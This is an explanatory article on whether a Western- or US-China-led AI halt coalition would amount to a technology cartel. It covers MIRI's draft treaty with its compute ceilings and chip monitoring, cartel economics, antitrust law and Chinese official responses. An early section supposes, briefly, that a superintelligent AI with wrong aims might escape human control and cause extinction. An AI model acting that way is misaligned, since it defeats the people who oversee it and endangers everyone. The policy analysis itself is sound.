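# The charge that a Western-led AI halt coalition would be a technology cartel

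## What an AI halt coalition would do

An AI halt coalition is a group of states that would agree to stop building more capable artificial intelligence and then try to bring in the rest of the world. None exists as of December 2026, but researchers have drafted treaties for one. In several of these proposals, a few powerful states begin and the others join later. Critics in China, India and other countries object that the states most likely to begin are already ahead in AI, so a halt would preserve their lead by stopping everyone else from catching up. This objection, the cartel charge, borrows from an old complaint about the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left five states with nuclear weapons and asked the others never to acquire them.

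The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The strength of the charge depends a good deal on what the coalition would stop, what it would allow, and who would need permission from whom.

### Why stop, and what makes a limit possible

People who want a halt fear superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An automated training process sets the billions of internal numbers that determine how a modern AI system behaves, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will try to do. A superintelligent system with the wrong aims might escape human control and cause human extinction. Advocates of a halt want to stop early because nobody knows how capable a system must be before that danger begins. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,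 compared the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

A limit is conceivable because progress in AI depends on a few inputs, one of which is physical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists three: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and most of it comes from specialised chips. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Frontier developers need thousands of chips, and a single H100, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, draws about as much power as a home, so large sites are hard to hide.

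Very few firms can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three firms make the fast memory they need. China has a domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips, but production is concentrated enough that inspectors could track most new chips from the factory.

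Algorithms are much harder to police. As researchers find better training methods, they need less compute to reach the same level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in under seven months at the fastest. A rule that capped compute but left research alone would start losing its effect immediately. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) argues that a compute limit by itself does not pause AI, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because data and algorithms keep improving.

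### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, on 18 November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues call its figures best guesses that negotiators would revise.

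The core of the draft is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over code and data for review, use only approved methods, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, since otherwise developers could keep improving an old model indefinitely.

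These thresholds are low. By the draft's arithmetic, a cluster of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Eight such clusters would reach the ceiling in three months and cost about $4 million, which a mid-sized company or well-funded university in many countries could afford. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times the permitted amount to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling this low as a buffer against better algorithms.

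Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that name a ceiling: MIRI's at 10^24, another at 10^25, and two at 10^27. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about 128,000 H100s for three months, a purchase of around $4 billion, to reach the highest ceiling, which is a thousand times MIRI's. Hardly anyone outside the richest companies and governments could do that. A lower ceiling is more cautious, but it would also restrict more developers in countries that have never built frontier AI.

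Better algorithms would let developers train more capable AI without exceeding the ceiling, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it. Its technical body could also approve training runs above the ceiling for purposes such as self-driving cars or medicine. Scher and colleagues admit that a ban on research is normally a bad idea but defend this one as unavoidable. In his talk, Scher called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points.

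Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each member state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored sites. Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Monitors would then follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and the governing council could cap the world's annual chip production.

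The draft permits inference, which means running an already trained model, so a company could keep selling a chatbot it had built before the halt. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Models like these, which exceed the ceiling but stay in service because they predate the halt, are called kept models. Some are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and no government could recall those. The rest belong to their makers. Much of the cartel charge is that a company with a strong private model could keep earning from it after a halt, while a newcomer in Bangalore or São Paulo could not lawfully train its equal.

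The permission depends on existing models not being catastrophically dangerous. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, applies that term to a model that could cause such harm directly or substantially help to build one that could. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves, but the later a halt begins, the less safe it is to assume that the models it allows are harmless. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed when a halt began, governments would have to monitor its use as well as its training. Monitoring use is far harder, because a model that took many thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the weights of even the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had kept no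 copy.

The draft has no end date, and Scher and colleagues say the restrictions could last decades. They would lift them once researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Finke prefers a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, doubts that a pause can last on goodwill alone. In Gan's model, compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still, so a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frontier in secret, and the other side has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for just under 19 months. The draft's main defence against this is its cap on chip production, which limits every country's supply.

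### Starting before everyone has joined

A halt in principle has to cover the whole world, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, but waiting for every government to sign would mean never starting. Scher and colleagues therefore consider which countries are closest to the frontier. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. The first members could use that time to persuade or press the rest, and the United States and China have the markets, military power and technology to apply that pressure.

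The United States and China are the leading states because they produce most frontier AI; all others are non-leading states. A non-leading state that joined later would do so by accession, which means entering a treaty that others have already made. Under MIRI's draft, it would accept the existing ceiling, research restrictions and monitoring. In return, it could own AI chips under supervision and buy new ones with a presumption of approval. But each sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of every member of the governing council, which at first would be only the United States and China. A country that hoped to build its own chip industry would therefore need both to agree.

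Countries that stayed outside would face heavier restrictions. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut off their rented computing and their access to AI models over the internet. Sanctions could follow. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes against a state that credible evidence showed to be working towards superintelligence, whether or not it had ever signed. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Access to chips is an incentive to join, as MIRI says, but a government that already buys chips freely might reasonably see the provision as a threat to take that access away.

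The charge also depends on who founds the coalition. The United States and its allies could adopt a halt and use their hold on the chip supply to impose it on others, China first among them, because TSMC, ASML and the big memory makers are all based in the United States or in places with close ties to it. But MIRI's draft has the United States and China lead together from the start, each with a veto, and Finke likewise assumes that China signs alongside the members of NATO. Scher and colleagues even list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. So it would be wrong to describe the main worked-out proposal as a Western scheme to hold China down. This may be less reassuring to a government in New Delhi or Brasília, which would be joining a bargain struck by others in either case.

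### A halt and a slowdown

A halt is a binding stop to training AI above an agreed limit. Under a slowdown, companies keep building stronger models, but at a reduced pace. People often confuse the two in public debate, especially since some AI companies began to favour restraint. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a slowdown under which "Progress will still seem fast".

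A slowdown and a halt need similar monitoring but differ more in their aims. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same monitoring of chips to slow, steer or stop AI development, and that a state which slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. A serious slowdown would therefore also push governments towards an international agreement. But the two affect countries further back quite differently. When only the leaders slow down, followers can use the time to close the gap. A halt that holds everyone under one ceiling stops followers from training past it, so the cartel charge applies much more strongly to a halt.

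### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have gone no further than talks and voluntary commitments on limiting frontier AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement is missing, and they sketch a six-stage path towards it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, lines of communication and advance notice of big training runs. Negotiations on a ban would start only in the third stage.

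Some of the early steps now have real counterparts. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' official statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Neither statement mentions a limit on training. Within a week, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*) and had instead announced an accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. The accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to stop.

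## What the word cartel means here, and the argument in premises

In September 2026, critics applied the word "cartel" to a proposed slowdown, which is much milder than a halt. Amodei published his essay proposing the slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, arguing that the companies broke US antitrust law by agreeing to hold back together (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said that the AI giants want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) carried a demand that the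 companies stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

These critics were talking about companies and a slowdown. A halt coalition would consist of states and would have only some of the features of a cartel.

### What economists call a cartel

A cartel is a group of independent firms that agree to restrict output or set prices to weaken competition and raise their profits. In their reference entry *cartels*, Levenstein and Suslow name three problems that a new cartel faces at once. Its members must agree on terms, stop one another from cheating, and deal with new firms that want a share of the profits.

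Cheating is tempting because a member that quietly sells more than its quota takes business from all the rest. Suppose n firms split a yearly cartel profit Π equally. A cheat can take the whole of Π for one year, after which the cartel collapses and the profit disappears. If δ is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a firm today, staying loyal pays when

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) > Π,

which reduces to δ > 1 − 1/n. With two firms, next year's dollar must be worth more than 50 cents today. With ten firms, it must be worth more than 90 cents. Small cartels of patient firms therefore hold together best.

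Successful cartels also monitor their members and penalise those who exceed their quotas, and when trust is low they often get a trade association to handle the information. British shipping cartels ganged up on smaller and poorer entrants to keep them out. Other cartels have asked governments for tariffs and regulations that exclude outsiders, or have restricted access to technology by pooling their patents.

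### What a halt coalition shares with a cartel, and what it lacks

A coalition modeled on MIRI's draft would restrict output, punish cheating and keep out entrants. Its members, who now compete to train stronger models, would stop training them. Inspectors would look for violations, and violators would face sanctions or worse. Newcomers would be subject to the training ceiling, and under Article I of the draft only members could own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The draft's list of approved training methods somewhat resembles a patent pool, since larger runs could use only those methods.

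But a cartel sells less so that it can charge more. Levenstein and Suslow cite a survey that put the median overcharge at about 25 per cent. A halt coalition would restrict the next, better product, not the amount or price of existing AI that its members' companies sold. Researchers have found no consistent link between cartels and innovation, whereas the purpose of a halt is to stop innovation at the frontier.

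The complainants also differ. An ordinary cartel harms buyers, and the Californian plaintiffs are buyers who expect less value from their subscriptions. The cartel charge against a halt comes mainly from would-be producers, who object that they could not enter the market.

The incentive to cheat would also differ. A firm that cheats on a cartel gets richer, but if advocates of a halt are right, a state that cheated its way to superintelligence might perish with everyone else. A state that believed them would therefore have little reason to try. One that did not would be tempted as a firm is, and the condition above would apply to it in much the same way.

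Wanting every state to join distinguishes a halt coalition from a cartel less than it might seem. A cartel of oil exporters could admit every country that has oil, because the threat to it is new oil that it does not control. A halt coalition would likewise welcome every state as a member but none as a new producer of frontier AI.

A halt would not legally be a cartel, at least under American law. The definition of a "hard core" cartel from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers agreements among competitors to restrict output, fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. The US Department of Justice reproduces the text. Under the per se rule, American courts usually condemn such agreements without hearing any justification. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms.

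Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applied these rules to a scheme in which AI developers stop work when a model fails a safety test. A lab that paused on its own would run little legal risk. Labs that signed a contract to pause together would risk condemnation under the per se rule. Labs that each made a separate agreement with a shared auditor could at least argue that the rule of reason applies. A lab that paused because the law required it would not violate antitrust law. Even the Californian plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

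If states enacted a halt by treaty and statute, companies that obeyed it would be safe from the cartel charge in court, leaving only the states to accuse. *International Cartels*, by Levenstein and Suslow, covers only private cartels, because governments may have much broader goals than profit and the law treats them differently. The charge against a halt coalition is thus moral and political. Courts normally condemn price-fixing without considering the reasons for it, but this per se rule does not apply to a coalition of states just because someone calls it a cartel. Anyone who makes the charge still has to consider whether the restriction has a good enough reason.

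### Four arrangements that resemble it

An arms control treaty limits what its own members have. START (1991) required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for setting a limit below the current maximum. But their draft would not require the leading states to scrap any models, so it is closer to another of their precedents, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and left existing warheads alone. AI is also a commercial product, so a freeze on models, unlike a freeze on warheads, might determine who earns money from the technology. In a debate summarised by ChinaTechNews (2026), one academic contrasted the nuclear arms race, which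 was about military power, with an AI race driven by economic motives.

A suppliers' export group, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agrees on what its members will sell and to whom, while the members keep making and using the goods themselves. A halt coalition would include such a group to control the chip trade, but it would also forbid its own members to train models past the ceiling. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) emphasizes this difference, arguing that nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, while MIRI's plan would stop anyone, including superpowers, from creating it. It instead compares a halt to a wartime alliance of rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. The comparison works for superintelligence, which nobody has, but less well for existing models, which would stay with their present owners.

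A club with open membership reserves certain benefits for members but admits anyone who accepts its rules, as the Montreal Protocol does for states that give up chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Outsiders can complain that joining is burdensome, but they cannot say that the members keep them out. MIRI's treaty would be open in this way, but its governing council would not be, because any state other than the two founders would have to negotiate for a seat.

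Chinese critics of the American companies have drawn a comparison to regulation captured by incumbents. The economist George Stigler, who also wrote the classic account of why cartels break down, argued that industries seek rules that protect their own interests. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, invokes his theory. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the paper that established companies could absorb the cost of extra tests and audits while later entrants would struggle. Capture requires a public authority that firms bend to their own ends, and in a halt coalition the founding states would be that authority. Companies could still capture part of it, for instance by influencing which training methods the inspectors approve, even if the founders had meant well.

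### The charge as an argument

The cartel charge has five premises:

1. Some states hold the strongest AI, and they keep it after the halt begins.
2. The halt stops other states from reaching the same level.
3. Holding the strongest AI gives a lasting advantage.
4. The founders alone write the rules and can change them.
5. The safety reason does not justify the unequal burden.

The conclusion is that the coalition wrongly keeps its founders ahead. The argument doesn't imply that the danger from AI is imaginary. Someone who fears superintelligence as much as MIRI does could accept every premise if they thought a fairer halt would be equally safe.

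Any of the premises could be false while the rest were true. For example, the leading states could keep their strongest models running but put them under the joint ownership of all members. Other states still could not train models as strong, and the founders might still control the rules, but no state would have superior models of its own. The leaders would still have more chips and more experienced engineers, and a critic could object to that advantage, but the halt would not have created it.

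Whether the halt stops others from catching up depends on how high the compute ceiling is. By the draft's figures, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which were near the frontier in 2025. MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would forbid training their successors at the same scale. A ceiling of 10^27, the highest in any proposal, would allow it. By the draft's arithmetic, a newcomer could match the compute of gpt-oss-120B in three months with about $20 million worth of chips. The strongest private models might still be out of reach, but mostly because of their cost, so the complaint would be about wealth unless export controls also kept the newcomer from buying the chips.

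The advantage might not last. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI include an end to the agreement, since broad restrictions forgo benefits. One example, which Gan analyses, is Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this plan, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Because compute would keep growing, a state that had fallen behind could catch up faster when the pause ended than when it began. The charge would then be only that other states had to wait five years, though that could still matter a great deal if the leaders used those years to take over foreign markets. This reply is much weaker for MIRI's draft, which could last for decades.

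Scher also replies that nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage over their opponents, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. This is a good reason to think that no state would gain by winning the race to superintelligence. But this argument does not address the models that the leaders would keep, which are profitable because they do not kill their owners.

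The premise about rule-making is almost literally true of the draft, since the founders can veto anything its technical body decides. The head of that body can change the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Other states may sit in on discussions if the council invites them. If those states had real votes, the halt might still burden them more than the founders, but they could try to change it, and the founders would no longer be solely responsible for the result.

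The last premise is the hardest to judge, because a reason for stopping may not justify stopping unequally. The OECD (2025) asks governments to exempt cartels from competition law only where the exemption is indispensable to a specific, overriding policy objective. Preventing human extinction would qualify as an objective, but the test also requires that the inequality itself be necessary. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that it is safer to go on using old models, whose behaviour people have observed, than to let latecomers train new ones, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That explains why a halt might treat old and new models differently, but not why the old ones should remain the property of companies in two countries.

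If safety did require the inequality, the charge would lose most of its moral force. A quarantine burdens one town more than its neighbours without being a plot against that town, though the townspeople might still have a claim to compensation.

### Motive, effect and procedure

People who make the charge mean different things by it. Some mean that the founders have a bad motive and want a halt because it would keep them ahead. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American executives were trying to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Motives are hard to establish from a proposal alone. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's essay, President Trump had called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that benefits China, and Chinese state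 media had called it an American strategy of containment. Even proof of a bad motive would not show that the halt worked as its founders hoped.

A critic can instead object to the unequal effect, whatever the founders intended. This version depends on the premises that the leaders keep their models, that others cannot match them, that the advantage lasts, and that the safety reason does not justify the inequality. It can hold even if the founders are sincere and do not control the rules. It is the easiest version to test, because evidence about ceilings, costs and the pace of catching up can support or refute it.

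Others object to the procedure. A government may refuse a rule it had no part in making, even if the rule treats every state alike, because those who wrote it could rewrite it later. Neither good intentions nor an equal ceiling answers this objection, and an offer of AI services would not either if the founders could withdraw it.

### Four invented cases

Under the economists' definition, the coalitions in the following cases all look equally like cartels, because their members restrict training, deny chips to outsiders and punish violations. But some versions of the charge hold up much better than others.

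| Case | Bad motive | Unequal effect | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders stop and destroy their best models | Hard to believe | Mostly gone | Stands if they wrote the rules alone |
| Leaders stop but keep their best models | Possible | Stands | Stands if they wrote the rules alone |
| States that are behind propose the halt | Fails against the proposers | Stands if the leaders keep their models | Mostly gone |
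| Every state votes for a halt that favours the leaders | Possible | Stands | Gone if the vote was free |

Suppose first that the United States and China adopt MIRI's ceiling and delete every model that exceeds it. Founders trying to preserve their lead would be unlikely to destroy the most valuable part of it. But the two countries would keep their engineers and their knowledge of how to build such models, so they would probably be the first to restart if the halt ended. Other states would also have to take the deletion on trust. If the deletion was real, "cartel" would describe the coalition poorly, though two governments would still be deciding for the rest.

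The charge fits best if the leaders keep their models, as in MIRI's draft. Even then the fit is imperfect, because the leaders also give up the stronger models they expected to build, which may be worth more to them than the old ones. A company that expected to win the race would have reason to resist this bargain, while one that expected to lose might welcome it.

Now suppose that Brazil, India and Indonesia draft the same halt and persuade the United States and China to sign. The leaders again keep their models, but the proposers have no lead to protect. They might reason that they were unlikely to win the race and would share its dangers anyway, so they would lose little from a halt. The leaders might have selfish reasons for accepting, but it would be odd to accuse the proposers of forming a cartel to shut themselves out. The unequal effect would remain, and a state that had no part in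 the proposal could fairly complain about it.

In the last case, every state has a vote and all of them approve a halt under which the leaders keep their models. If they voted freely, the founders no longer make the rules alone, and the states that carry the larger burden have judged that safety is worth it. That is evidence against the charge, though not conclusive. A government that would lose its supply of AI chips by voting no, as it could under MIRI's draft, is not voting freely. A frightened government could also vote yes because the only alternative was no halt at all, and still think, with good reason, that the leaders should have offered a fairer one.

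## What China says about technological hegemony and exclusive blocs

China would be the main target of a halt that the United States and its allies imposed through the chip supply, but one of the two founders of a halt under MIRI's draft. The Chinese statements closest to the cartel charge address neither case. Officials and state newspapers were responding to American export controls on chips, to technology groups led by the United States and, in September 2026, to American executives who called for a slowdown. Judging how Beijing would respond to a halt requires working out which of these complaints would apply to it.

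The speakers also differ in authority. President Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state, sets the official position. Ministries write it into policy documents, and foreign ministry spokespeople repeat it when journalists ask but rarely add much. Qiushi, the party's theory journal, explains the party's thinking to officials. State newspapers such as Global Times are blunter, and the scholars they quote give their own views, although editors choose whom to quote.

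### An equal right to develop AI

China's basic policy text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The ministry opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and barriers based on "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It says every state, large or small, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. The United Nations circulated the text as an official document.

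China released the Initiative a day after the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on selling AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A800 and H800, according to the International Business Times. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad, and the government can refuse. Because of the American controls, Chinese AI developers cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, and Chinese chipmakers cannot freely buy the machines they would need to make equally good ones.

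The Initiative's principles give grounds both for and against a halt. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and a single training ceiling for everyone would be an equal rule, but it would also limit everyone's right to develop AI. The objection to exclusive groups concerns states that obstruct other countries, so it applies much more to a Western halt imposed on China than to one whose founders also stop. MIRI's draft would still be hard to reconcile with the ministry's call for decisions by consensus and a stronger voice for developing countries, because two governments would make the decisions.

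Even in 2023 the ministry wanted AI to remain under human control. It suggested sorting AI systems by risk and testing them accordingly, but it did not propose halting development at any level of risk.

### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

In his keynote address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called on states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, described the second remark as a longstanding Chinese complaint and linked it to the American-led restrictions. Washington justifies its chip controls on grounds of national security.

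Xi also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI. He was talking about poorer countries falling behind, and he proposed helping them with skills and tools. A halt that stopped those countries before they reached the frontier might fit the phrase, but the divide he described already exists without a halt.

Near the end of the speech's Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more urgent it is to improve measures against loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She was less sure what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she saw no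 clear sign that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' worry about misaligned goals.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested in the same collection that the subject had moved up the agenda because Chinese models were approaching the frontier. While they lagged, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now, in Lu's view, China needs to engage with the dangers if it wants to lead on governance. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

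However, Xi did not suggest stopping AI development. He called AI a new engine of economic growth, urged countries to seize a rare opportunity, and compared AI in China to a fine horse that gallops "with both speed and stability". He also encouraged open source, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

### Pax Silica and the demand to choose

Pax Silica is a non-binding framework that the United States launched in late 2025 to cooperate with allies and partners on AI supply chains, including chips and critical minerals. Its signatories include Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. Chinese officials see it as the kind of exclusive group that the 2023 Initiative opposed.

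In June 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to Western coverage of the rivalry between China and the United States by saying that AI should not be "owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest and ..." (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). China would hold one of the two founding seats under MIRI's draft. If Beijing took Mao's principle literally, it would have to object to that arrangement too, because China is itself a major country.

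In August, Reuters saw a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). The department planned to warn governments that joining China's competing framework would probably exclude them from the American-led coalition, and to urge them to "choose deliberately". Lin Jian, another foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that every country has the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs. The State Department declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it sent the letter in that form.

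The letter was about supply chains, but a Western halt coalition could exert the same kind of pressure by withholding AI chips, and Lin's answer would then apply almost unchanged.

The group became more formal in November, when ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns protecting sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They agreed to share the task of protecting critical supply chains, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links this to competition with China. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's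 *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

China's foreign ministry repeated that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs in AI. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article by staff reporters at the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, went further. It said that taking part in AI governance should not become "a privilege granted by a handful of countries", and that the strong should not turn "advantages into barriers to the development of others". It also dismissed the group's principles as feeble and argued that American export controls had helped China's own chipmakers grow. If so, the controls are less effective at locking in a lead than the complaint implies.

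Neither Pax Silica nor the declaration limits what its members may train, and in that respect both resemble a suppliers' export group. Beijing's complaint about exclusive blocs is strongest against this kind of arrangement. A halt would be open to much the same complaint if its founders kept the bloc and only added a limit on training.

### The answer to the slowdown

Guo Jiakun, a third foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to a proposal closer to a halt. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, a Reuters journalist asked him about the American executives' call to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's English-language report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI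 governance* (2026).

The English wording suggests that Guo thought people were exaggerating the dangers of AI, but the Chinese is more ambiguous. In Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), he criticises those who spread all kinds of "threat narratives". The question he was answering, which appears in full in Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), had presented China as a threat, so Guo may well have been rejecting that idea rather than the fear of AI itself.

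His longer answer the next day supports this reading. A Bloomberg journalist asked him to elaborate and assess the risk that people might use AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), Guo repeated Xi's July sentence about loss of control word for word. He said China took the risks of AI very seriously and pointed to a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before, which updates the official classification of risks. He also said a few countries or companies acting alone could hardly produce an effective solution, and the United Nations should be the main channel. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea of slowing down.

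The American proposal gave him reason for caution because Amodei wanted China to cooperate in pacing AI development while the United States kept restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to the computing power needed for frontier AI. She says each government wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint.

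MIRI's draft only partly answers Lee. Its presumption of approval for members who buy chips would largely end the American controls on chips, but the founders' veto over chipmaking machines would let the United States keep blocking their sale. China would have the same veto but much less use for it, because American allies make the best machines.

### Hegemony in the state press

Chinese officials mostly speak of monopoly. The Commerce Ministry, for instance, accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" after American agencies said Chinese developers were copying American models' abilities by training on their output. The state press uses "hegemony" more often and makes the charge more harshly. A Global Times editorial of 13 September, which ABC News quotes, called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook".

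Two articles in the same newspaper make the argument closest to the cartel charge. In the first, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports the views of Xin Qiang, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University. Xin argues that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages or to hold back other countries. He objects to the effect of the rules, whatever their founders intended, and worries that rivalry will leave the major powers without basic safeguards. He leaves room for rules that do not favour those already ahead.

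In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecom industry analyst Ma Jihua says that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". He thinks Chinese progress has made American companies nervous, but doubts that any company will slow down itself. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade adds that talk of runaway AI gives firms an excuse when huge investments have not bought them a decisive lead.

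Ma claims that the leaders want to freeze their lead and that they will cheat. The second claim is an objection to a slowdown that relies on trust. A verified halt would address it much better than the first, because inspectors would be there to catch cheating, but the halt could still freeze the leaders' advantage.

Qi's article also presents both the executives' wish to slow down and the American government's refusal of a moratorium as ways to contain China. That is possible, but if slowing down and racing ahead both count as evidence of containment, it is hard to imagine an American policy that would count against it. Xin's version is more useful because one could check it against a treaty's text. Amodei's own terms also give Xin's version some support. Chen cites a Reuters report that Amodei would limit any slowdown by democracies to what preserves the American lead over China.

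### A rival organisation in Shanghai

China has also founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Shortly before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement with China to establish it. Ng and Chan name Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan among them. State media described it as an intergovernmental organisation that promotes global AI governance, and Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

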